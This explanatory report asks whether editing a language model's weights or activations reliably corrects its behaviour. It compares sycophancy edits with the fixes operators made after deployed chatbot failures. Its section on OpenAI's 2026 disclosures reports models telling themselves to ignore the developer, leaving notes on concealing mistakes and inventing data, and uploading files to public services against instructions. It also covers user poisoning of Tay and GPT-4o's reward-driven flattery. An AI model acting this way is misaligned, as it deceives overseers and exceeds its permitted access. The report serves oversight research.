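# Does editing a model's internal structure reliably change its behaviour? The evidence for human oversight

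## What does it mean to correct a model by editing its internals?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it rather than write rules for its behaviour. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts a huge body of text well, and further training on ratings of its answers turns it into a chatbot. When the chatbot misbehaves, there is no faulty line of code to look up. Its operators can change its instructions, screen its answers or train it again. Researchers have also tried a more direct repair, finding the numbers inside the network that produce the behaviour and changing them. Such a deliberate change to chosen numbers is an *internal edit*.

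People who oversee AI systems need to correct faults as well as detect them, and editing a model's internals is one possible way to do so. Before applying an edit to a system that millions of people use, they would like to know what else it will change. Whether edits can remove faults with predictable side effects is an empirical question, and readers need a rough picture of what is inside a model to follow the evidence.

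### What there is to edit

*Weights* are the numbers a network learns in training. They stay fixed while people use the model, so an edit to a weight affects every later conversation until someone reverses it. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. Because it computes new ones for each input, an edit to them lasts only as long as the operator keeps applying it.

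Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token has a vector, called the *residual stream*, that passes up through the layers, and each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the final vector, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, a residual stream of 1,536 numbers per token and 1.54 billion weights. The MLPs hold three quarters of this model's weights.

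The MLP's correction has a simple form:

x ← x + Wh, where Wh = Σⱼ hⱼwⱼ

Here x is the residual stream at one token, h is the list of activations of the MLP's hidden units, W is a matrix of weights and wⱼ is its j-th column. The hidden units are called *neurons*, and the Qwen model has 8,960 per layer. Each neuron adds a fixed vector wⱼ to the stream, scaled by its activation hⱼ. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed treating this as a memory, in which a neuron's incoming weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text and wⱼ is the value it retrieves. Researchers still use this interpretation, for instance in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026).

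By the same formula, replacing wⱼ with wⱼ + δ immediately changes the stream by exactly hⱼδ. This change is large when the neuron is strongly active and zero when it is inactive. *Steering* changes the stream directly. The operator picks a *direction* v, a vector that is supposed to represent a concept or behaviour, and adds it to the stream at strength α while the model runs: x ← x + αv. Koltcov and colleagues point out that editing columns of W amounts to steering that switches on only when certain neurons fire.

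An editor can compute exactly how an edit changes the stream at the point where it is made, but still not know how it will change the chatbot's behaviour. Every later layer passes the altered stream through nonlinear functions, and once one token of the answer differs, all the text after it can differ too.

### Where a person can intervene

Weights and activations are the innermost of six places at which people change how a model behaves.

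| Where | What the person changes | What the person must understand first |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The answer, after the model has produced it | What a bad answer looks like |
| System prompt | The operator's text ahead of the user's conversation | How the model responds to instructions, usually by trial and error |
| Training data and reward | The examples the model learns from and the scores its answers earn | Which examples or scores taught the fault, and what new ones will teach |
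| Rollback | The whole model, for an earlier version | Which version lacked the fault, and what else will go with the newer one |
| Activations | Numbers the model computes while it runs | Which direction goes with the behaviour, and at which layer and strength to apply it |
| Weights | Chosen numbers the model has learned | Which weights cause the behaviour, and what else depends on them |

Rollback differs from the other methods because it replaces every weight and requires almost no understanding of them. This makes it attractive in an emergency, as when OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. Ordinary retraining also changes weights, but the training procedure determines which ones change and by how much, whereas in an internal edit a person (or a tool acting for one) makes that choice.

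*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared interventions that need no training, at the input, inside the model and at the output. Anyone can read, log and revise a prompt, but a small change of wording can make it overshoot or do too little. Internal methods require access to the model's hidden states or weights, so customers who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot use them. In tests on four open models of 7 to 70 billion weights, prompts tended to make answers safer but could make them less truthful and more biased, and led to more refusals of harmless requests. Internal methods did better on truthfulness and bias but often made the models less useful in general. All the internal methods tested edited activations rather than weights.

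An editor has to know much more to change a model's internals than to add a filter or a prompt. The main reason to do it anyway is that a filter or prompt leaves the unwanted tendency in place. A filter catches only some of the outputs the tendency produces, and a prompt that counteracts the tendency may fail when a message is worded differently. If the tendency has an identifiable cause in the weights, an edit could remove that cause. Edits also take far less computation than continued training, according to *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025).

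The remaining attraction is accountability. Developers who identify the neurons that produce flattery, and show what happens when those neurons are switched off, give an outside reviewer a claim to test, whereas a report that retraining improved the scores gives the reviewer little to examine. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), an experiment in which one AI system edits another's weights, applies this standard by instructing the editor to find the responsible components and "change them in a way you can justify with evidence". In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a similar standard for the whole field of interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. They would judge the field by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside it.

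### Five tests for an edit

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop flattering users, and an engineer proposes an edit to the model's internals. Judging whether the edit is any good requires answering five separate questions.

- *Efficacy*: does the edit change the targeted behaviour? The chatbot should stop agreeing with a user's wrong answer.
- *Generality*: does the change hold in other wordings, contexts and consequences where it should hold? The chatbot should also stand firm when the user pushes back, or when the subject is a poem instead of a physics question.
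- *Specificity*: does behaviour that nobody targeted stay as it was? The chatbot should still write code, and should still give way to a user who is right.
- *Durability*: does the change survive further training, further edits and long use?
- *Foreseeability*: can the editor say before making the edit what it will change, and turn out to be right?

Efficacy, generality and specificity have counterparts in research on editing facts. Researchers in that field score an edit on the rewritten statement, on paraphrases of it, and on knowledge that should not have changed (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*).

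Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested an edit very like the engineer's in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* Their target was factual sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user favours a wrong one or doubts the right one. They collected 512 examples of a model giving in and estimated, for each weight w, how much less likely those answers would become if w were zero. The estimate is −w·∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is a loss that rises as the answer becomes less probable. They used a matching set of 512 ordinary questions and instructions to identify weights to protect. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring unprotected weights to zero, about one in ten million, in each of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, they also tried system prompts, including one that asked the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing.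 The table below gives the results for Llama in percent; lower is better in every row except the last.

| Measure | Original | 1,000 weights at zero | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in, wordings used to choose the weights | 57.4 | 37.5 | 21.8 |
| Gives in when the user pushes back after the answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 25.1 |
| Gives in when the user offers an argument | 89.7 | 55.4 | 79.2 |
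| Positive feedback on users' own work | 49.4 | 49.9 | 25.3 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 57.0 | 57.7 | 35.9 |

The edit was partly effective. Llama still gave in more than a third of the time, but the improvement came from the choice of weights, since zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same matrices left the rate at 57.4. On Llama, the prompt looks better than the edit except in the last row, where it made the result 21 points worse. On Qwen, the same prompt only reduced the rate from 51.3 to 48.3, while the edit reduced it to 29.4.

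Judging efficacy also requires a measure that captures the fault. Koltcov and colleagues report weight edits that raised a small model's score on second-order differential equations by 24 to 32 percent. The score measured how closely the notation of each answer matched a reference, and a separate check showed no gain in the share of correct solutions.

How widely the edit works depends on what the engineer meant by flattery. The reduction carried over to new phrasings, to a question set not used to choose the weights, and to users who pushed back or argued. But the edited Llama praised users' mathematics, arguments and poems as generously as before, and Qwen's average for praise rose from 42.2 to 47.9. Shapira and colleagues suspect that "sycophancy" is one word for several unrelated mechanisms. If so, a single edit should not be expected to change them all, and a company that tested only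 factual questions would announce that it had fixed sycophancy when its users still encountered it every day.

The edit made Llama harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. Scores on reading, knowledge and coding tests stayed within four points of the originals on both models, but those tests don't measure how a model responds to correction. To measure that, the experimenters took questions the model had got wrong and had a source described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert, name the right answer. This raised the log-odds of the right answer (the logarithm of its probability over that of all the other options) by 6.14 in the original Llama, but by only 2.86 in the edited one. The experimenters then chose weights afresh, using only examples with reliable sources and no opinion from the user. Of the thousand weights originally chosen, 30 percent came up again in Qwen and 39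 percent in Llama, against about 1 percent for a control built on plain factual recall. Prompts and steering also made the models harder to correct, so the problem was not specific to weight editing. Yielding to a user's opinion and accepting a reliable correction seem to share internal machinery.

Standard scores can miss worse side effects than this. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares what a model writes before and after a change. In one case study, this comparison revealed promotional content and occasional hate speech that barely affected scores based on single-token answers.

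Testing whether an edit lasts requires training the edited model on something unrelated, then testing it again. Cheng and colleagues did this for edits to facts, and the results varied widely. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 by one method, light training on commonsense questions cut the edits' success rate from 93 to 50 percent. After 1,000 edits to an older model, GPT-J, by a different method, full training on the same questions left the rate at 99 percent. An edit to reduce flattery might behave like either, and testing it only right after the edit would not show which.

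The gradient estimate was itself a forecast, and it got the direction right. Its known weakness is that it treats weights one at a time, while two weights with small individual effects may have a large joint one. Shapira and colleagues also had reason to suspect the damage to useful correction before they looked for it, but that reason came from observing how models behave, not from reading weights. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 percent. When the same suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. Models that defer less to users also defer less to credible sources. Work on forecasting side effects from a model's internals has begun with steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) correctly predicted the direction of the side effects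 they flagged as largest in 68 to 78 percent of cases.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried a different edit against sycophancy in *A Few Bad Neurons*. They used a classifier to find the roughly 3 percent of MLP neurons most predictive of sycophancy and retrained only those. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, the preference for the sycophantic answer fell from 90 to 50 percent on philosophy questions but rose from 50 to 80 percent on political questions. The larger Gemma-2-9B showed the same split. The paper's text counts the political questions among the improvements, but its tables show worse results on them for both models, which is a reason to check each test separately before accepting a summary that an edit "works".

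### Reading a structure and predicting an edit

Discussions of editing a model's internals often conflate two claims. The first is that people can read a structure inside a network, meaning that they can say what it represents. The second is that changing the structure has the effect the reading predicts. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, just as a thermometer shows the temperature of a room but pushing its needle down does not cool the room. An edit to a network may not have the predicted effect because later layers do not use the information about a behaviour that is present in the activations, because the behaviour has a second route that the edit leaves open, or because the structure also does other jobs.

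*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, recovered a model's knowledge almost perfectly, but methods for using that knowledge to correct the model's errors at run time were unreliable. Shapira and colleagues had a probe that recognised sycophantic answers with 99 percent accuracy on familiar wordings, yet steering only reduced the rate at which Llama gave in to users from 57.4 to 55.0 percent. That comparison is suggestive at best, because the probe and the steering direction were different vectors and the steering acted at a single token. The probe's accuracy, at its original threshold, also fell to chance when users pushed back after an answer.

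The label on part of a model may also be a poor guide to what editing that part will do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Automatic methods then describe each feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found that these descriptions typically name the topic of the texts in which a feature is active, which may not match the effect of turning the feature up or down. An overseer who turns down a feature labelled "flattery" therefore can't tell from the label alone whether the model will flatter less.

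*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations help predict its behaviour. AI agents were given a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated how likely the change was to alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also consult one of three tools that describe activations, including sparse autoencoders. Agents with a tool predicted no better than agents with the conversation alone, for either of two target models and with predictors from three companies. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's descriptions explicitly identified the concept as a cause of the behaviour in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the change mattered. The study changed prompts, so it bears only indirectly on edits to weights or activations,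 but it weakens the assumption that an overseer can predict what a change will do from a description of the model's internals alone.

An edit can also work when nobody has correctly interpreted the model's internals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that if adding a vector reliably makes a model refuse more requests, the experimenter has found a way to control refusal but has not yet shown that the vector is the variable the model itself uses for refusal. That control may be enough for an operator who wants a chatbot to behave better right away. It is less useful to an overseer, who without knowing the mechanism can predict whether the edit will hold in a new situation only from the situations already tried. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns, for example, that steering may suppress the visible symptoms of a fault and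 leave the computation behind them unchanged.

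## What did operators change when deployed chatbots failed?

Several companies have published accounts of how they corrected serious failures in their public chatbots. Five cases between 2016 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare the fault, the operator's diagnosis and the repair. In most of them, the records also show whether the repair lasted.

### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Unlike the language models described so far, Tay kept learning from its users after release. It added every conversation to a database and trained on it, according to Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2020). A "repeat after me" command made Tay echo a phrase and learn it.

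Users noticed this and sent Tay racist and abusive messages, which it began to imitate. One evening it told a user that humans were "super cool", and by the next morning it was writing that it hated everybody. The timestamps on these two tweets are more than twelve hours apart, although Rivas and colleagues, who reproduce them, say the change took minutes. Microsoft's staff first edited individual tweets, and some users protested. The team took Tay offline about 16 hours after the launch, when it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised on 25 March.

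Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". It had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay beforehand, and its similar Chinese chatbot, Xiaoice, had held 40 million conversations without major trouble. Rivas and colleagues placed more blame on Tay's design, which had no filter for what it should learn from. Both explanations can be true, but the design was something Microsoft could fix. Correcting what Tay had already learned would have helped only until the next hostile users arrived, so a lasting fix had to change what it learned from.

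Microsoft never released such a fix. On 30 March, while testing repairs, the team accidentally put Tay back online, and it repeatedly tweeted that its users were too fast and should rest. The message reached more than 200,000 feeds. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Lee had said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay had still not returned four years later.

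### Bing's "Sydney", February 2023

Microsoft's next notorious chatbot was part of its search engine, the new Bing, which launched in February 2023. Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4 among the models behind it. Users adopted the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, for the persona they met in long conversations. Journalists and researchers got the chatbot to become "emotional" and reveal internal information, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). It also wandered off topic and was sometimes rude.

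*The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post announcing the changes, attributed the failures to very long sessions, which "can confuse the underlying chat model". From 17 February, Bing ended each session after five turns, a turn being one question and one reply, and allowed each user 50 turns a day. It also cleared the context between sessions so that the old conversation could not influence the new one.

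Microsoft's cap on conversation length was a change to the product. It could prevent misbehaviour that occurred only in long conversations, even if the operator didn't know why length mattered. But it also blocked long conversations that were going well. Microsoft argued that few people would notice, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure leaves out shorter conversations that the cap also cut off, such as a useful one of ten turns.

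Users complained, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns a session and 60 a day. TipRanks' *Microsoft increasing limits on Bing chat sessions* quotes a post in which Microsoft now described the original trouble as "a handful of cases". By 25 March the limits were 20 turns a session and 200 a day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Microsoft also began testing a choice of tone, from Precise to Creative, according to its post *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*. The cap worked while it was tight, but that is weak evidence about the model, because Microsoft had prevented the conditions that led to the fault.

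### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These problems did not depend on hostile users or unusually long conversations. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

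OpenAI trains new versions of a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

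Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Let the main signal take 1 point off a flattering answer, and let each of two new signals add 2 points to it. If only one new signal is present, with 20 percent of the total weight, flattery still loses:

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4

With both present at 20 percent each, flattery wins:

0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2

A developer who tested each signal alone would have approved both. OpenAI gave no weights for its real signals and reported no experiment that removed the changes one by one, so its diagnosis is plausible but unproven. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* adds that the update may also have included changes to the system prompt.

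OpenAI tested the model extensively before launch. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting it, since people often like being agreed with. A few expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the users' approval and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

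By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly mitigated much of the harm, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The episode lasted about five days.

The rollback removed the whole update, including its flattery and any benefits of the memory and data changes. It reduced sycophancy only to the older model's level, which OpenAI described as "more balanced". To prevent a repeat, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let concerns about a model's personality block a launch, and offer early versions to volunteers. It also promised users a choice of several default personalities.

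### Grok, May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people publicly on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports. xAI's explanation was that someone had altered the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, without authorisation, to direct a specific response on a political topic.

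Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the prompt change and said the person responsible had circumvented its review process for prompts. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, xAI's other measures were to publish Grok's prompts, change the review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. In both incidents the chatbot was easy to repair, and the weak point was control over who could edit the prompt.

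Grok's failure in July was harder to explain. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that prepares Grok's input went live. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and paused Grok's replies in the evening.

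Several days later xAI named the code update as the root cause. The update had restored old instructions about how to treat users' posts, and these made Grok susceptible to the posts' content, including extremist views. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The faulty code was active for 16 hours. xAI deleted it, reworked the surrounding system and published the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. But the prompt line and the code had changed within days of each other, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

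Elon Musk, xAI's owner, put more emphasis on the model than on its instructions. He wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to find a prompt that would avoid both "MechaHitler" and the opposite political extreme, but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. His remedy was a new model with more selective training. Both accounts could be right. The old instructions told Grok to follow the posts it was answering, and its training on the open internet had given it plenty of ugly material to draw on. Deleting the instructions removed the trigger but left that material in the model's weights.

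The name "MechaHitler" came back within days. On 15 July, xAI said that when users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes found the viral meme (Willison, 2025). When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompts again. By then the original failure was on web pages that the chatbot consulted, and xAI could not remove it from them by changing its own code.

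### The goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

The harm in the last case was trivial, but the case is by far the best documented. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company saw little cause for alarm and took no further action at that point.

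The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found it concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", which implies about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of the whimsy, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

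To check, OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. The signal was meant to reward playfulness, but it unintentionally rewarded mentions of goblins too.

That left the third of the mentions that came from outside Nerdy. OpenAI tracked the habit during training and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward makes the habit more common in the model's training answers, developers reuse some of those answers as examples for further training, and the model then shows the habit more readily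 everywhere. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI's repair had four layers:

- It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which reduced the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It removed the reward signal that favoured them.
- It filtered training data containing creature words.
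- For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction to the prompt.

OpenAI needed the prompt because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the prompt forbids any mention of goblins, the other listed creatures or any other animal unless clearly relevant. This ban is broader than the fault, which never involved most animals. It also works only while it is in the prompt, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin line for users who want the creatures back. Only models trained after GPT-5.5 can show whether the changes to rewards and data fixed the fault.

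In April 2025 OpenAI responded to the flattery problem partly by offering a choice of personalities, reasoning that no single default could suit everyone. A year later it traced the goblins to its training of one such personality. A reasonable response to one failure had created the setting for another, though the connection is loose because offering a choice of personalities doesn't require a faulty reward.

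| Case | Cause the operator named | What the operator changed | How long it took | Did the fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | A coordinated attack by users | Took the bot offline | 16 hours | Yes, by ending the product, apart from an accidental return |
| Bing, 2023 | Long sessions confused the model | Capped the length of sessions | Cap in the month of launch | The cap worked by preventing long sessions, and rose from 5 turns to 20 in five weeks |
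| GPT-4o, 2025 | Training changes that combined badly | System prompt, then the whole model version | About 5 days | Yes, back to the older version's level of flattery |
| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorised change to the prompt | Reversed it and tightened review | About a day | A different failure followed in July |
| Grok, July 2025 | A code update that restored old instructions | Prompt line, code, then prompts again | 16 hours until the pause, days for the rest | "MechaHitler" resurfaced through web search |
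| Goblins, 2025–26 | A reward signal that favoured creature words | Personality, reward, training data and prompt | About 5 months from first check to explanation | The habit increased in GPT-5.5, which was already in training |

### Did any operator edit the model's internals?

None of the remedies that Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI announced in these cases involved selecting particular weights or activations and editing them. The GPT-4o rollback and the changes to the goblin reward do affect weights, but nobody selected which weights to change.

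OpenAI's disclosures of September 2026 are another place to look, because they concern much newer models and the company had promised to be more open. It published six reports of misbehaviour:

- An unreleased model from its Astra family wrote instructions into 27 of its own context summaries, some telling it to ignore the developer and feel no "obligation to be subservient".
- GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes about concealing mistakes and inventing missing data.
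- A model searched public code for exposed access keys, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
- Models uploaded files to public sites without asking, to obtain citations or image-search results.
- Models working on separate training tasks used an internal software repository as a message board.
- Agents with instructions to use only local files shared a workbook through public hosting services.

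*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) both cover all six of OpenAI's incidents, and neither mentions an internal edit as a remedy. The response they describe is a disclosure procedure, under which OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents reflected both insufficient security controls and models that had advanced faster than expected. Unlike the chatbot cases, all six incidents occurred during training or evaluation (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

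OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an earlier problem in which a model built for long tasks got round its restrictions during internal use. The company said it paused access, wrote new evaluations, trained the model further, and added monitoring and user controls before restoring limited access.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company added classifiers for GPT-5.6 that read the model's activations to detect attempts at cyberabuse. The classifiers do not change the activations. In separate research, OpenAI studied why training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it misbehave in many others. It found an internal pattern that became more active when this happened. Raising the pattern's activity made the model less aligned, and lowering it made the model more aligned. OpenAI has not reported using this method to repair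 a deployed chatbot.

The lack of published reports of internal edits is limited evidence that no operator tried one. Operators choose what to publish, and public accounts may leave out technical steps. An engineer at one of these companies may have tried an edit and dropped it. According to the public record, operators under pressure announced other remedies, all of which required far less knowledge of the network.

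### Do the failures show that opaque systems cannot be corrected?

Someone who distrusts neural networks could draw from this history the sweeping conclusion that nobody can correct a system whose workings nobody can read, and that developers should therefore return to more transparent systems, such as rule-based ones. Much in the five cases supports the premise that nobody can read these systems' workings. Experienced companies tested their chatbots and still did not foresee the failures. Microsoft had stress-tested Tay, and the results of every quantitative check OpenAI made on GPT-4o supported launching it. The goblins increased over several releases before OpenAI found the reward that caused them, and by then the next model was already learning from contaminated examples.

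The repairs also removed more than the unwanted behaviour. Microsoft shut Tay down and capped the length of Bing's conversations, and OpenAI withdrew an entire GPT-4o update. On the five tests for an edit, these repairs usually did well on efficacy, at least for a while, but poorly on specificity. Nobody publicly showed that they had removed the unwanted tendency from an existing model and left the rest unchanged.

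Most of these failures could still be corrected. OpenAI stopped the worst of GPT-4o's flattery within five days, and xAI stopped Grok's "white genocide" replies in about one. Neither company had to understand the network to do so. Several of the causes were also visible outside the network. The May instruction to Grok was written in English, and Tay's habit of learning from anyone was a design decision. The goblin reward was a scoring rule that OpenAI's staff could test on pairs of answers, and they found it without examining any neurons. When the operator's own text or scoring rule is at fault, a more transparent network would make the diagnosis somewhat easier at best.

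But operators who can read a prompt or reward may still be unable to predict its effect. Anyone at xAI could read the line about politically incorrect claims, but it is hard to believe that anyone there expected "MechaHitler". OpenAI knew that its Nerdy reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins still spread beyond it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand" their prompts. How a prompt or reward changes behaviour depends on the network, and the network's opacity hinders operators more in predicting the effect of a change than in finding a cause afterwards.

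The sample is also skewed. These five cases are well known because the chatbots failed in public, and operators rarely publish detailed accounts of faults they caught before launch or fixed quietly. The cases therefore don't show how often correction fails, only that it can be late, coarse and incomplete, even at companies with strong incentives to do it well.

These cases provide very little evidence about internal edits. When an operator fixed a chatbot with a rollback and never reported trying an edit, we can't conclude that an edit would have failed or worked less well. Researchers have since tested steering and weight edits as ways to reduce flattery, and those experiments are much better evidence about edits than the flattery crisis itself.

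The cases suggest that an edit would have been more useful for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, OpenAI could return to a previous version whose behaviour it already knew. GPT-5.5 had learned its habit before anyone knew the cause, the previous version also mentioned goblins, and retraining from scratch would have been far out of proportion to the problem of a few metaphors. OpenAI instead added a line to the prompt, which left the habit in the weights, where any user could bring it back with one command. A reliable way to remove one small, well-described tendency from a finished model would have suited this problem well.

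## Are models built to be readable easier for people to correct?

OpenAI's engineers could read the prompt and test the reward behind GPT-5.5's goblin habit, but they could not read the weights that encoded it. Some researchers want to avoid this problem by building AI from parts that a person can read, so that whoever finds a fault can also change the part responsible. Engineers have built such systems for more than forty years, long enough to ask whether people do correct them more easily.

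### The case for readable structure

Burges, Hart and colleagues (2016), in *A Base Camp for Scaling AI*, call a system *correctable* if people can fix its errors in a way that improves its performance on new cases and adds no new errors, or only a controllable few. This definition covers both generality and specificity. They call a system *interpretable* if its designer can easily understand why it makes the assertions it does, and they treat interpretability as a useful step towards correctability, though perhaps not a necessary one. They criticise the simplest repair in ordinary machine learning, adding labelled examples and retraining, as clumsy. Retraining can turn correct answers into errors, the examples are expensive to gather, and developers have little control over whether the new model solves the original problem.

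To see how well readable parts could work, they built a classifier that judges whether a person speaking to Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, intends to buy something. A *teacher*, who needs no programming skills, writes patterns such as a verb meaning "buy" followed by a noun for some kind of goods. The patterns draw on WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from specific to general, so one pattern covers many wordings. The teacher runs each pattern over labelled sentences, looks at the mistakes and revises the pattern. The finished classifier had 24 patterns and fitted on one page. On a test set of 504 sentences it did about as well as LUIS, Microsoft's machine-learning service for such tasks. LUIS was a simple statistical model that mostly counted words, so matching it on one narrow question is a fairly modest result.

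During teaching, the system suggested "get" as a more general version of "buy". When the researchers later edited the patterns by hand, this substitution improved results in some patterns and produced many false alarms in others. They could read every word of both versions of each pattern, but they found out which patterns to change by running them on the training sentences.

In *The five Is*, Wahde and Virgolin (2021) propose building whole conversational agents this way. Their agent would reason in readable steps, explain those steps to users, and keep its facts separate from its procedures. A person would teach it new skills in conversation, and it would check with the user before storing anything, a safeguard that Microsoft's chatbot Tay lacked. To answer "which is the second largest city in France?", the agent would find all French cities, sort them by population, pick the second largest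 and return its name.

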